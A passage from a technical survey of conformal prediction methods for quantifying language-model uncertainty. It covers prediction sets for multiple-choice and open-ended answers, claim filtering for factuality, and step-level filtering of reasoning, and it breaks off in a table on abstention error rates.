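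With the same prompt format, the chat versions of Llama-2 had larger prediction sets than the base models at every size, although the two smaller chat models were more accurate. This fits the other evidence that post-training makes probabilities less informative, but these models are now several generations old.

The method also works without token probabilities. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 each question fifty times and used the share of answers for each option as its estimated probability. The resulting sets contained the correct answer 90.4% of the time and averaged 1.65 options. To check the approximation, they tested Qwen-72B both ways, and its sets averaged 2.43 options with sampling and 2.33 with token probabilities.

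### Newer multiple-choice results

Mariya's test used 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical questions, with three error rates, both with and without temperature scaling. Average coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. The table shows the results at 90% coverage with LAC and rescaled probabilities.

| Model and language | Accuracy | Average share of options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option |
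|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

With random scores, a set would have to include 90% of the options to reach the target coverage, so the Arabic sets from Jais ruled out almost no more options than chance would. The exams, subjects and numbers of options differed between the two languages, so the results don't show that Arabic itself caused the larger sets. Both models were small and ran at reduced numerical precision. More accurate models should give much smaller sets.

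Results for models that also process images follow the same pattern. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) reports that LAC gave the smallest sets for most of these models and that more accurate models had smaller sets.

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) applied LAC and APS to systems that search for documents before answering. It turned open-ended tasks in health, science, mathematics, programming and general text into multiple-choice questions, using Gemini to write plausible wrong options. Higher accuracy often went with smaller prediction sets, but this relationship did not hold when the search returned irrelevant documents. A set may then be small because a misleading document has made the model confident.

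The conversion makes coverage easy to define, but it also makes the task easier, because the correct answer is always on the list and the model only has to recognise it. Coverage of 90% among four listed options does not imply that the same system would write a correct answer 90% of the time.

### What set size says about one question

A small set usually means that the model's first choice is more likely to be right. Ye and colleagues grouped InternLM-7B's answers to general-knowledge questions by the size of their sets:

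| Options in the set | First choice correct, LAC | First choice correct, APS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 93% |
| 2 | 60% | 82% |
| 3 | 41% | 64% |
| 4 | 40% | 42% |
| 5 | 32% | 35% |
| 6 | 13% | No such sets |

LAC sets with one option were right 80% of the time, compared with the model's overall accuracy of 48% on this task, so set size was a useful signal. But 80% is below the 90% coverage target. The guarantee allows this because larger sets can make up the difference. Suppose 60 of 100 questions have sets with one option, and 50 of those sets are right. The other 40 questions have sets with every option, which always contain the correct answer. Total coverage is then 90%, even though only 83% of the single answers are right.

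Kumar and colleagues found less of a problem with LLaMA-13B. In most subjects, sets of every size, including those with one option, had coverage close to 90%. A likely reason is that LLaMA's probabilities were better calibrated. Its expected calibration error was between 0.01 and 0.07, depending on the subject, compared with 0.16 for InternLM-7B on the questions in the table. A user can check the coverage of one-option sets by counting how often they are right in a labelled test sample.

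The 90% is also not the probability that a larger set contains the correct option. A set of all four options always contains the correct one, if there is one, but doesn't help the user choose between them. In a set of two, the options need not be equally likely. In the example with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.25, A is still the model's preferred answer, but the set doesn't show how much more likely A is to be right than B. To estimate that, the user needs a rescaled probability for each option, which can be computed from labelled answers, as the conformal threshold is.

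## Prediction sets for open-ended answers

A conformal method can score every option of a multiple-choice question, but most questions people ask a language model have no list of options. The possible answers to "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" include every string of tokens the model could write. Several are correct, such as "Mary Shelley", "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" and "It was Mary Shelley".

Methods for free text sample answers from the model and select a prediction set from them. Coverage is then the probability that the set contains at least one correct answer. Researchers need an automatic check to decide which answers are correct, so the guarantee covers only whether the set contains an answer that the check accepts. If 90% of sets contain an accepted answer, but for 5% of all questions the only accepted answer in the set is false, the true coverage is 85%.

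### The sampling ceiling

A prediction set built from samples can contain only answers that the model has produced. If 20% of questions have no correct sample, coverage cannot exceed 80% under any selection rule, even one that keeps every sample.

More samples raise this ceiling, but often slowly. If each independent sample has a probability p of being correct, the chance that k samples include a correct answer is:

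1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose p, the chance that a sampled answer is correct, is 0.6 for 60% of the questions, 0.05 for another 20%, and 0 for the rest. Coverage can then reach at most 68% with ten samples per question, 73% with twenty, and just under 80% with a hundred. More samples cannot raise it above 80%, because the model never answers the last group correctly.

Users can estimate the coverage ceiling as the fraction of calibration questions with at least one correct sampled answer. The methods below differ most in how they handle coverage targets above that ceiling.

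### Calibrating when to stop sampling

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, add samples to a growing set until the set seems likely to contain an acceptable answer. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its length-normalised probability is too low, or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it to the set.
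3. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The confidence score can be the highest answer probability in the set or the sum of the probabilities. Computing either score requires only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, so the method works with grey-box access.

The procedure has three thresholds, for probability, similarity and set confidence, while the split conformal algorithm sets only one. Quach and colleagues therefore use a procedure called Learn Then Test. For each combination of thresholds, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the permitted rate α. If the set has no acceptable answer for f of the n calibration questions, the p-value is:

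p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ f)

Here p is the probability of seeing f or fewer failures if the true error rate were exactly α. Suppose there are 100 calibration questions, α is 0.1, and the user accepts a 5% risk of a bad calibration. A single combination passes with four failures (p = 0.024) but not with five (p = 0.058), so it must succeed on at least 96% of the calibration questions to certify 90% coverage. With 1,000 questions, it can fail on about 8%. Testing many combinations requires a further correction, because one of them could pass by chance. Among those that pass, the method picks one that gives small sets and draws few unnecessary samples.

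With at least 95% probability over the choice of calibration questions, the sets contain an acceptable answer for at least 90% of new questions. This guarantee is stronger than the split conformal one, which averages over possible calibration sets. But it requires the questions to be independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't cover conversations where each prompt depends on the last.

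If the target is above the sampling ceiling, usually no combination passes the test. The method then returns no thresholds, and the user must accept a higher error rate, allow more samples or find a better model.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions, news summaries and reports on chest X-rays. Over 100 trials, the average error rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, both confidence scores gave sets less than half the size of those from a baseline that takes a fixed number of samples and rejects none. Adding rejection to the baseline made its sets similar in size to the full method's, so most of the reduction came from rejection. The highest-probability score's main advantage was avoiding unnecessary samples. These comparisons cover only the error rates that the method could achieve.

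The three tasks also used different checks. A trivia answer had to match a reference exactly, apart from capitals, articles and punctuation. A summary needed only a ROUGE-L score of 0.35, so coverage there is about word overlap with a human summary, and an accepted summary can still contain a false statement. It is safer for a check to be too strict than too lenient. Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the calibration check rejects some good answers but never accepts a bad one, although the sets may be larger than necessary.

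### Scoring samples by frequency

A user without token probabilities could try to estimate them by sampling the model repeatedly and counting how often each answer recurs. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculate that estimating a probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, can take 9,604 samples. Conformal prediction needs only a ranking, so they take a few dozen samples or fewer and use each answer's frequency as a rough score.

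Frequency alone produces many ties, because an answer's share of ten samples can take only ten values. A threshold that falls on a tie has to admit every answer with that value. Su and colleagues break the ties with two further terms:

s(x, y) = −F(y) + λ₁ H(x) − λ₂ S(y)

F is the answer's frequency, H is the entropy of the sampled answers divided by its maximum, and S is the similarity between the answer and the most frequent one. The most frequent answer has no similarity term. H is the same for every answer to a question, so it affects only comparisons between questions.

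Suppose ten samples for the *Frankenstein* question contain "Mary Shelley" six times, "Mary W. Shelley" twice and "Bram Stoker" twice. The last two tie on frequency. If their similarities to "Mary Shelley" are 0.9 and 0.4, and both weights are 0.2, the three nonconformity scores are −0.52, −0.30 and −0.20, so "Bram Stoker" now has the highest. On trivia questions at an error rate of 20%, the extra terms reduced the average set size from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27.

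When none of the sampled answers to a calibration question is correct, Su and colleagues give that question a score of infinity, which counts it as a failure. If such questions make up less than α of the questions, with some margin for chance, the threshold is finite and the usual argument applies. If there are more of them, the threshold becomes infinite. In theory, the prediction set then includes every possible answer, but in practice it includes only the sampled ones, and coverage stays below the target. The paper states its coverage theorem without this exception.

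Su and colleagues compared the score, which they call LofreeCP, with conformal methods based on token probabilities. The table gives average set sizes for Llama-2-13B.

| Questions and error rate | LofreeCP | Standard conformal, token probabilities | Quach and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 20% | 2.19 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| TriviaQA, 30% | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| WebQuestions, 35% | 5.33 | 4.61 | 4.54 |
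| WebQuestions, 40% | 2.68 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| WebQuestions, 50% | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.27 |

LofreeCP gave the smallest sets except at the strictest WebQuestions target, where token probabilities gave smaller ones. All the methods came within two percentage points of their coverage targets. But the lowest error rates reported are 20% and 35%, far above the 10% common in multiple-choice tests. A likely reason is that a set built from sampled answers can't include a correct answer the model never sampled.

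When the permitted error rate is high, many sets are empty. At a rate of 45% on TriviaQA, LofreeCP's sets averaged 0.66 answers, so at least a third were empty. An empty set means that no sample met the threshold, which may be useful to know, but empty sets also lower the average size and make the method look more precise.

### Guarantees limited to answerable questions

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, avoid the ceiling by assuming that every question has at least one correct sample. Their score also needs only text. It first groups the samples into K clusters by meaning, then combines the frequency F of an answer's cluster with its similarity S to an answer yₖ from each cluster:

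U(y) = 1 − λ F(y) − (1 − λ) × (1/K) Σₖ S(y, yₖ) F(yₖ)

Suppose eight of ten samples have one meaning and two have another, the similarity between the meanings is 0.3, and λ is 0.5. The uncertainty is about 0.39 for the common answer and 0.79 for the rare one. Dividing by K also raises the uncertainty of every answer when the samples have many different meanings.

For each calibration question, Wang and colleagues take the score of the correct sample most similar to the reference answer. They then set the threshold with the split conformal algorithm. Calibration excludes questions with no correct sample, and the proof assumes that the new question has one too. The guarantee is therefore:

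P(the set contains a correct answer | at least one sample is correct) ≥ 1 − α

If 20% of questions have no correct sampled answer and α is 0.1, a guarantee limited to the other questions ensures only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% coverage over all questions. A user can't tell which new questions have a correct sample without knowing the correct answer. Wang and colleagues report that coverage met the target for seven models on four datasets, but such figures need to be multiplied by the share of questions with a correct sample to give coverage over all questions.

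A version of the score also works as a hallucination detector. Averaged over five instruction-tuned models, its AUROC was 0.822 on TriviaQA and 0.674 on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 0.769 and 0.558 for semantic entropy. An earlier text-only score based on the similarity between samples came within 0.023 of it on all four datasets and was slightly ahead on one, so most of the advantage comes from comparing meanings rather than from the particular formula.

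#### Calibrating on token entropy

TECP, the token-entropy method of Xu and Lu, has the same restriction. It first discards every question for which none of the ten samples is close enough in meaning to the reference answer, then draws both the calibration and the test data from the remaining questions. Its coverage therefore applies only to questions that the model can answer within ten tries. TECP scores an answer by summing its token entropies, which tends to penalise long answers.

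The calibration scores come from correct answers, as a coverage guarantee requires. Xu and Lu also allow a variant that uses the scores of all candidates, which they call more conservative. In that variant, the threshold would reflect how uncertain the model's samples usually are, without directly measuring the uncertainty of the correct ones.

Even with correct answers only, the written procedure pools the scores of all correct samples, so a question with ten correct samples counts ten times as much as a question with one. Suppose 50 easy calibration questions have ten correct samples each, and 50 hard questions have one each, with higher entropy than any correct sample from the easy questions. The pool then has 500 low scores and 50 high ones. At an α of 0.1, the threshold is the 496th smallest of the 550 scores, which is a low one. The sets therefore miss the correct answer to every hard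 question, and coverage is about 50% instead of 90%. Using one score per question, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

The reported results are hard to interpret. Xu and Lu define their main measure as the share of sets that contain at least one good answer, but its values are mostly below 0.1 when α is below 0.2, which would mean that the sets almost always fail. The values make sense only as failure rates, in which case they are roughly on target.

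The prediction sets contained close to nine of the ten samples at an α of 0.1 and about one at an α of 0.9. A score unrelated to correctness would give the same sizes, but they could also arise if nearly all the samples were correct after the filtering. The sets at 90% coverage removed only about one sample in ten, so they give no evidence that token entropy helps pick out correct answers.

### Estimating the probability of an unseen answer

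*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, a 2025 conference paper by Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, adds an "everything else" label to the candidates to represent every answer the model has not produced. A set with this label always counts as covering the correct answer, so any coverage target becomes achievable, but the set no longer rules out any unseen answer. The aim is to use the label as rarely as possible.

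To decide when to include it, they estimate the missing mass, the probability that the correct answer is not among the samples. They use the Good-Turing estimate, which Kalai and Vempala applied to facts in training text. Here it is the number of meanings that appear exactly once, N₁, divided by the number of samples, t. The nonconformity scores are:

- 1 minus the estimated probability of the answer, for an answer the model has produced
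- 2 − N₁/t, for "everything else"

The second score is never below 1, so the label enters a set only after all the sampled answers have. If ten samples contain one meaning five times, another twice and three others once each, the estimated missing mass is 3/10 and the label's score is 1.7. If all ten samples agree, the missing mass is 0 and the score is 2. With a threshold of 1.8, the label would enter the set in the first case but not in the second.

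The method, CPQ, also sets the number of samples for each question and keeps sampling while another sample would noticeably reduce the missing mass. Noorani and colleagues estimate that reduction as 2N₂/t², where t is the number of samples so far and N₂ is the number of meanings that appear exactly twice. With ten samples and one such meaning, another sample should reduce the missing mass by about two percentage points. They choose the stopping point on separate calibration questions so that the average number of samples fits a budget.

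The coverage guarantee requires only exchangeability, so it holds even if the model is confidently wrong, although the sets then become less useful. When all the samples for a question give the same wrong answer, the estimated missing mass is 0 and the calibration score is 2. If this happens for more than a fraction α of the calibration questions, the threshold rises to 2 and every set includes "everything else".

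The table compares CPQ with Quach and colleagues' method and SCOPE-Gen, a later variant of it. Noorani and colleagues added the extra label to both and gave all three methods the same average number of samples.

| Task | Coverage target | Sets with "everything else", Quach and colleagues' method | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
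| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

Subtracting these percentages from the measured coverage gives the share of questions whose set contained the correct answer without the label. On mathematics, this was about 79% for CPQ and 23% for the method of Quach and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favours CPQ, because only CPQ was designed to avoid the label. It does so by keeping sampled answers, so its sets also tend to contain more of them. Each task had 250 or 300 questions, half of them used for calibration, and the results varied widely between random splits.

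### Comparing the guarantees

The same "90% coverage" can therefore mean different things:

| Method | Input needed | Questions that count | If the target is above the sampling ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quach and colleagues | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | All | Usually returns no thresholds |
| Su and colleagues | Text only | All | Keeps every sample and misses the target |
| ConU | Text only | Those with a correct sample | Reports coverage without the other questions |
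| TECP | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Those with a correct sample | Reports coverage without the other questions |
| CPQ | Text only | All | Adds "everything else" to more sets |

These differences matter for Ashby and colleagues' finding that text-only scores tended to give smaller coverage errors and smaller sets than scores based on token probabilities. They reviewed 106 studies, selected from an initial 488, and analysed the performance of 30 methods. They suggest that text-only scores may avoid the poor calibration of token probabilities and be less sensitive to how a model splits text into tokens or samples them. Agreement between samples may also be a more direct sign that an answer is correct or stable. This fits the larger gap between the two types of score on open-ended tasks, where wording varies most.

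Ashby and colleagues call the settings they compared heterogeneous, and studies also differ in how they choose their questions. A text-only study that drops the questions its model never answers correctly can reach 90% coverage with smaller sets than a study that keeps them. The label "logit-free" can also be misleading, as it is for TECP.

The experiments by Su and colleagues are better evidence because they tested all the methods on the same questions. The results support the review's conclusion, but the lead over token probabilities was under 3% on TriviaQA at an error rate of 20%. Su and colleagues' score also had two extra terms with tuned weights, while the standard method used only the answer's probability. Frequency alone gave much larger prediction sets. The advantage may therefore come from the information about meaning and disagreement, which a user with grey-box access could combine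 with token probabilities.

### Rewording the question

The methods so far deal with different wordings of the answer, but rewording the question can also change a model's probabilities. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) averages each candidate's nonconformity score over several paraphrases of the question.

The tests mainly used multiple-choice questions, so this method does not remove the sampling ceiling. The main version also needs white-box access because it trains a small classifier on the model's hidden states to predict the correct option, then uses the classifier's probabilities in place of the model's own.

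If the same procedure rewords both the calibration and the test questions, the two sets remain exchangeable and the guarantee holds. If only the test questions are reworded, the proof requires the extra assumption that paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same distribution of wordings as paraphrasing the original. Real paraphrasing tools are unlikely to meet this assumption exactly, because they tend to have their own style.

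The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B when only the test questions were reworded, averaged over five datasets. The coverage target was 90% and each question had six options. The last column gives the average number of options that entered or left the set when the wording changed.

| Source of the score | Wordings per question | Coverage | Set size | Options changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 1 | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
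| Model's own probabilities | 6 | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Classifier on those probabilities | 1 | 89.7% | 2.20 | 0.24 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 1 | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Classifier on hidden states, also trained on paraphrases | 1 | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Classifier on hidden states, also trained on paraphrases | 6 | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Most of the reduction in set size came from training the classifier. Averaging over six wordings made the classifier's sets slightly smaller and more stable, but without a classifier it made the sets less stable and lowered coverage to 86%. The third row is the most relevant for grey-box users. There, a classifier trained on the option probabilities reduced the average set from 2.89 options to 2.20.

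Some of the classifier's gain may be specific to these datasets. Its accuracy gain on document summaries, from 60% to 94%, is large enough to suggest that it learned patterns in how the false options were written. Open-ended questions have no fixed options whose scores can be averaged, so a user would have to sample answers to every paraphrase and match them by meaning. Six paraphrases with ten samples each would require sixty answers per question.

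## Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

Someone who asks for a biography has little use for a set of ten sampled ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed returning a single answer with its doubtful claims removed. Their method, conformal factuality, uses calibration data to decide how much to remove so that the remaining claims are all correct with probability at least 1 − α.

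### From claims to a threshold

The method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, short statements that can each be checked separately.
2. A scoring method gives each claim a confidence.
3. The system keeps only the claims whose confidence is above a threshold.
4. A language model merges those claims back into a text.

Suppose an answer contains five claims:

| Claim | Confidence | Correct? |
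|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Yes |
| B | 0.90 | Yes |
| C | 0.70 | No |
| D | 0.60 | Yes |
| E | 0.40 | No |

To remove both false claims, the system must keep only claims with a confidence above 0.70. It then keeps A and B but loses the true claim D, because the false claim C has a higher confidence than D. A perfect score would rank every true claim above every false one, so the system could remove the false claims without losing any true ones.

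The user doesn't know which claims in a new answer are false, so the threshold has to come from labelled calibration answers. Each calibration answer's nonconformity score is the highest confidence among its false claims, or 0 if it has no false claims. The answer above has a score of 0.70. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as in the split conformal algorithm.

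For example, nine calibration answers might have scores of 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.92. With an α of 0.2, k is 8 and the threshold is 0.80, so the system keeps A and B. With an α of 0.1, the threshold is 0.92 and only A remains. With an α of 0.4, the threshold is 0.55 and the system keeps A, B, C and D. This output contains a false claim, which is one of the failures that the 40% error rate allows.

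The guarantee follows from the same argument about ranks. With an α of 0.2, the new answer's highest-scoring false claim is at or below the threshold at least 80% of the time, and in those cases the system removes all the false claims.

This standard is hard for long answers to meet, because a single false claim counts as a failure. If each of twenty claims had an independent 98% chance of being correct, all twenty would be correct only 67% of the time.

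### The corresponding prediction set

The output shown to the user represents a prediction set, which contains every statement that entails the output, meaning every statement that would make it true. If the output is "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", the set includes "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" and "Lincoln was born in Louisville, Kentucky". The output is correct exactly when the set contains the true account.

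Removing a detail makes an answer less specific, which enlarges the set of accounts compatible with it. An answer with no claims is compatible with every account. Conformal factuality can therefore meet any target without being limited by sampling, if necessary by returning nothing.

The guarantee covers the claims as split and labelled. It extends to the final text only if the merging step adds no claims. It also depends on which labels count as correct. In their tests, Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted factual and subjective claims as correct.

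### Results on biographies, questions and mathematics

They had GPT-4 write biographies, answer real search queries (Natural Questions) and solve competition problems (MATH), then labelled the claims in 50 answers of each kind. The table gives approximate results when each claim's confidence is based on how often it recurs in other samples.

| Task | Answers without a false claim, before | After filtering | Claims kept |
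|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | About half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | About three quarters |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | About 90% |

At an α of 0.2, the method removed about half the claims from most biographies, rather than simply returning some answers whole and withholding the rest. On mathematics, it could remove an error and leave a partial solution. In one problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and got one wrong. The filter removed that step and kept the two correct ones.

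Across repeated splits of each set of 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, average factuality closely followed the target. Factuality in individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a user with only 25 calibration answers could get a noticeably higher error rate than requested.

The share of claims kept is also a poor measure of whether the remaining text is useful. When prompted about John Estes, GPT-4 produced a list of four people with that name and a note that it needed more information to identify the one the user meant. The filtered version describes only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. Each claim in it may be true, but a reader who wanted a different John Estes no longer sees that the name is ambiguous.

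### Which score to use for claims

Mohri and Hashimoto compared two practical scores for a claim, GPT-4's stated confidence in it and its frequency. To measure frequency, GPT-4 writes five more answers at a temperature of 1 and counts how many contain the claim. Both scores were useful, and frequency worked particularly well. However, frequency takes more computation, because each answer requires five others and further calls to compare them. It also has only six possible values, so they used the stated confidence to break ties.

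They did not test scores based on token probabilities. The splitting step often rewords a claim, but the probabilities belong to the tokens of the original answer. To use these scores, a user can trace the claim back to those tokens, as claim-conditioned probability does, or apply P(True) to the reworded claim.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) scored claims with a weighted combination of P(True), frequency, stated confidence and the claim's position in the answer. On medical questions, with a 90% target, the combination kept 39% of claims, compared with 24% for frequency alone. Token probabilities may have contributed to this gain, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the other scores. Any grey-box user with labelled claims can try the same combination, since the guarantee holds whichever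 score is used.

### When too little of the answer is left

Keeping 39% of an answer still means losing most of it. Cherian and colleagues object that conformal factuality often removes too much to be useful, because confidence scores are only weakly related to truth. They asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering with a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it.

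The first remedy is to let the target vary by prompt. Part of the labelled data is used to train a model that predicts, from features of the prompt and answer, how high the target can be while the system still keeps at least 70% of the claims. Other labelled data are then used to calibrate the threshold for these varying targets. The user receives the filtered answer with its own probability of being free of errors.

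These probabilities are calibrated in groups. For example, among answers with a stated probability between 70% and 75%, about that share should contain no error. In the medical test, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rates. Most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. The user gets a longer answer in place of a short one that is probably correct. The longer answer is more likely to contain an error, and its stated probability shows how much more likely. A reader can reasonably prefer the longer answer for travel tips but not for drug doses.

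The second remedy is to learn a better score, as in the combination above. Ordinary training can't easily optimise the number of claims kept, because a small change in a weight usually moves no claim across the threshold and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Cherian and colleagues replace the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve during training and calculate how the threshold moves when the weights change. After training, they restore the sharp cut-off and calibrate it on data not used in training, which preserves the guarantee.

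The labels in the medical test may exaggerate the losses. GPT-3.5 judged whether a reference response supported each claim, and a language model had written many of those responses. GPT-3.5 would count a true detail as an error if the reference omitted it, a mistake that Valjakka and colleagues found to be common among judge models. Such mislabeling raises the threshold and removes more true claims.

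On biographies, where the scores were less informative, varying the targets was not enough to keep 80% of the text and still state a reasonably high probability. Cherian and colleagues also had to allow up to three false claims per biography. Mohri and Hashimoto had tried a similar relaxation, requiring only a chosen fraction of the remaining claims to be correct, and found that it helped little.

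### Claims that depend on each other

A biography can lose a sentence without making the next one false, but a step in a proof often depends on earlier steps. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem about points on a straight line. The solution calculates the slope in two ways and sets the results equal. Conformal factuality removed the second calculation but kept the step that uses it, so the reader can't tell where the equation came from.

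Coherent factuality requires each remaining step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. To enforce this, GPT-4o draws a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it relies on. The system drops steps whose estimated risk is above a threshold, then drops any step that relies on a dropped one. Calibration finds the risk level at which each labelled solution would first contain an error or a gap, and the usual conformal rule turns these levels into one threshold.

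Suppose step 2 relies on step 1, step 3 relies on step 2, and step 4 stands alone. The risks of the four steps are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.4 removes step 2, so step 3 must be removed too, even though its own risk is below the threshold.

A version of the risk score reduces such losses by averaging a step's own risk with the median risk of the steps that build on it. Step 2 then has a risk of (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35, so at the same threshold all four steps would stay. In practice the threshold would also change, because the calibration answers must also be rescored.

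On MATH, this method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the steps. Using the graph only to clean up the original filter's output also gave coherent solutions, but it removed more steps than the target required. At an α of 0.1, giving the filtered solution back to the model to complete reduced the error rate from 28% to 11%, compared with 17% for solutions from the original filter.

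The method depends on a usable graph, and GPT-4o had trouble drawing one for long solutions. A bad graph doesn't by itself invalidate the lower bound on factuality if people label the filtered solutions directly. But the less laborious labels that Rubin-Toles and colleagues used for calibration depend on the graph being right. They checked the results against direct human labels on MATH and found them within the expected range. The graphs made no sense for biographies, because the facts in a life story mostly don't follow from one another.

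#### Learning the risk of a step

Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, found that the graph method, with its hand-made scores, still removed up to 60% of true steps when the target error rate was below 10%. They extended the training idea of Cherian and colleagues to graphs, where a decision about one step affects all the steps that depend on it. They replaced each yes-or-no decision with a smooth function during training and used the original algorithm for testing.

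Their score combines up to 30 features of a step, including its frequency in other samples, a model's judgement of whether it follows from earlier steps, and its position in the graph. On 202 MATH problems solved by GPT-5-mini, with an average of 7.3 steps each, the method kept 1.76 steps per problem at an α of 0.03, which is 141% more than the 0.73 kept with the hand-made score. It still removed about three quarters of the steps, and coverage was up to half a percentage point below the target. At α from 0.05 to 0.08, it met the target and kept 60% to 105% more steps than the hand-made score.

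It rejected every step when α was 0.02 or less. GPT-5-mini had solved 81% of the problems without error, which left few errors to learn a threshold from. Hittesdorf and colleagues expect larger datasets to help. The gains were less consistent on FELM, a set of 710 problems with shorter solutions, where the hand-made score kept more steps at some error rates.

In one example, a correct twelve-step solution used an unusual but valid technique that the model rarely repeated, so frequency scoring rejected all twelve steps, while the learned score kept nine. For a step that never recurred in the samples, most of the support came from its links to other steps and its late position in the solution. Neither is direct evidence of truth, since a well-organised but wrong solution could have both. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling of wholly wrong solutions influenced these graph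 features, so the learned weights may not carry over to other data.

A classifier trained on the same features to predict whether steps are correct kept almost no steps at strict targets, probably because the conformal threshold depends on the highest-scoring false steps. A classifier can be accurate on average and still give a few false steps very high confidence, which is enough to raise the threshold above the scores of most true steps.

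#### Stopping during generation

All these methods remove claims only after the answer is complete. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces ITCR, which checks the solution after each new step and stops when its risk score crosses a threshold. Because ITCR never removes a step from the middle, each step it keeps still has the earlier steps that support it.

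To calibrate the threshold, the researchers take the labelled solutions that contain an error and record the risk score at the first false step. For an α of 0.1, the threshold is near the bottom tenth of these scores, so about 90% of such solutions would have stopped in time. The proof requires that the score never fall as the solution grows, since a solution could otherwise cross the threshold and later appear safe again. ITCR adds a penalty for every step to prevent this. The researchers estimate its size from the calibration data, so the condition is likely but not certain to hold for new solutions.

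They also offer the opposite guarantee, that the output contains every true step, but also some false ones. The table shows the results for both guarantees at an α of 0.1.

| Dataset | Outputs with no false step | Steps kept | Outputs with every true step | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90.8% | 35% | 89.4% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 92.1% | 27% | 90.2% | 4% |
| World-knowledge questions | 89.9% | 25% | 90.0% | 10% |

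Meeting the first goal still removes most of the solution, partly because ITCR discards everything after the stopping point, including steps that don't depend on the error. Meeting the second removes little, but leaves about half a false step per solution on average. The learned risk score was not always needed. On MATH, using the highest risk of any single step instead also met the target and kept slightly more than the learned score did, 36%.

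A test of how well the model revises its answers gives a better argument for stopping early. Llama-3.1-8B answered 500 GSM8K problems and then reconsidered its answers using either ITCR or the earlier graph method. ITCR corrected 43% of the wrong answers and made 16% of the right ones wrong, while the graph method corrected 12% and made 70% wrong. These percentages are consistent with 257 right and 243 wrong answers at the start, in which case accuracy would have risen from 51% to 64% with ITCR and fallen to 21% with the graph method.

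That drop conflicts with the benefit Rubin-Toles and colleagues reported from returning filtered solutions to a model. The two studies used different models and instructions for revising an answer, and a small model may be worse at handling missing steps. Results for two other small models also favoured ITCR, but the GSM8K results cover only 50 questions per model.

### Answers based on retrieved documents

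When a system searches for documents before answering, the guarantee is usually that those documents support the claims in the answer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies claim filtering to systems that search several times, rewriting the query and adding evidence at each stage. It counts an output as reliable if the evidence supports every remaining claim, so a claim copied from a mistaken document can pass. It separately measures how much of the answer remains after filtering.

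Retrieval can also bring in distractors, material that looks relevant but misleads. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested their effect on biographies with Qwen3-4B by adding distractor claims to the test answers at a rate of 25%. A threshold calibrated without distractors no longer met the factuality target. Adding enough distractors to the calibration set restored the target level, probably by making the threshold stricter, but left more answers empty. A user would also have to guess how many distractors to add, since the rate in practice is usually unknown.

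## Deciding when to answer and when to abstain

Removing doubtful claims works for a biography, but the answer to a short factual question usually has only one claim, so a system can only give the answer or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". It usually answers if the uncertainty score is at or below a threshold. The right threshold depends on which error rate the user wants to limit, and three error rates are easily confused.

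Suppose a model would get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it had to answer them all. With a threshold, it answers 300 and gets 60 of those wrong.

| Error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate: the share of all questions that get a wrong answer | 60 / 1,000 | 6% |
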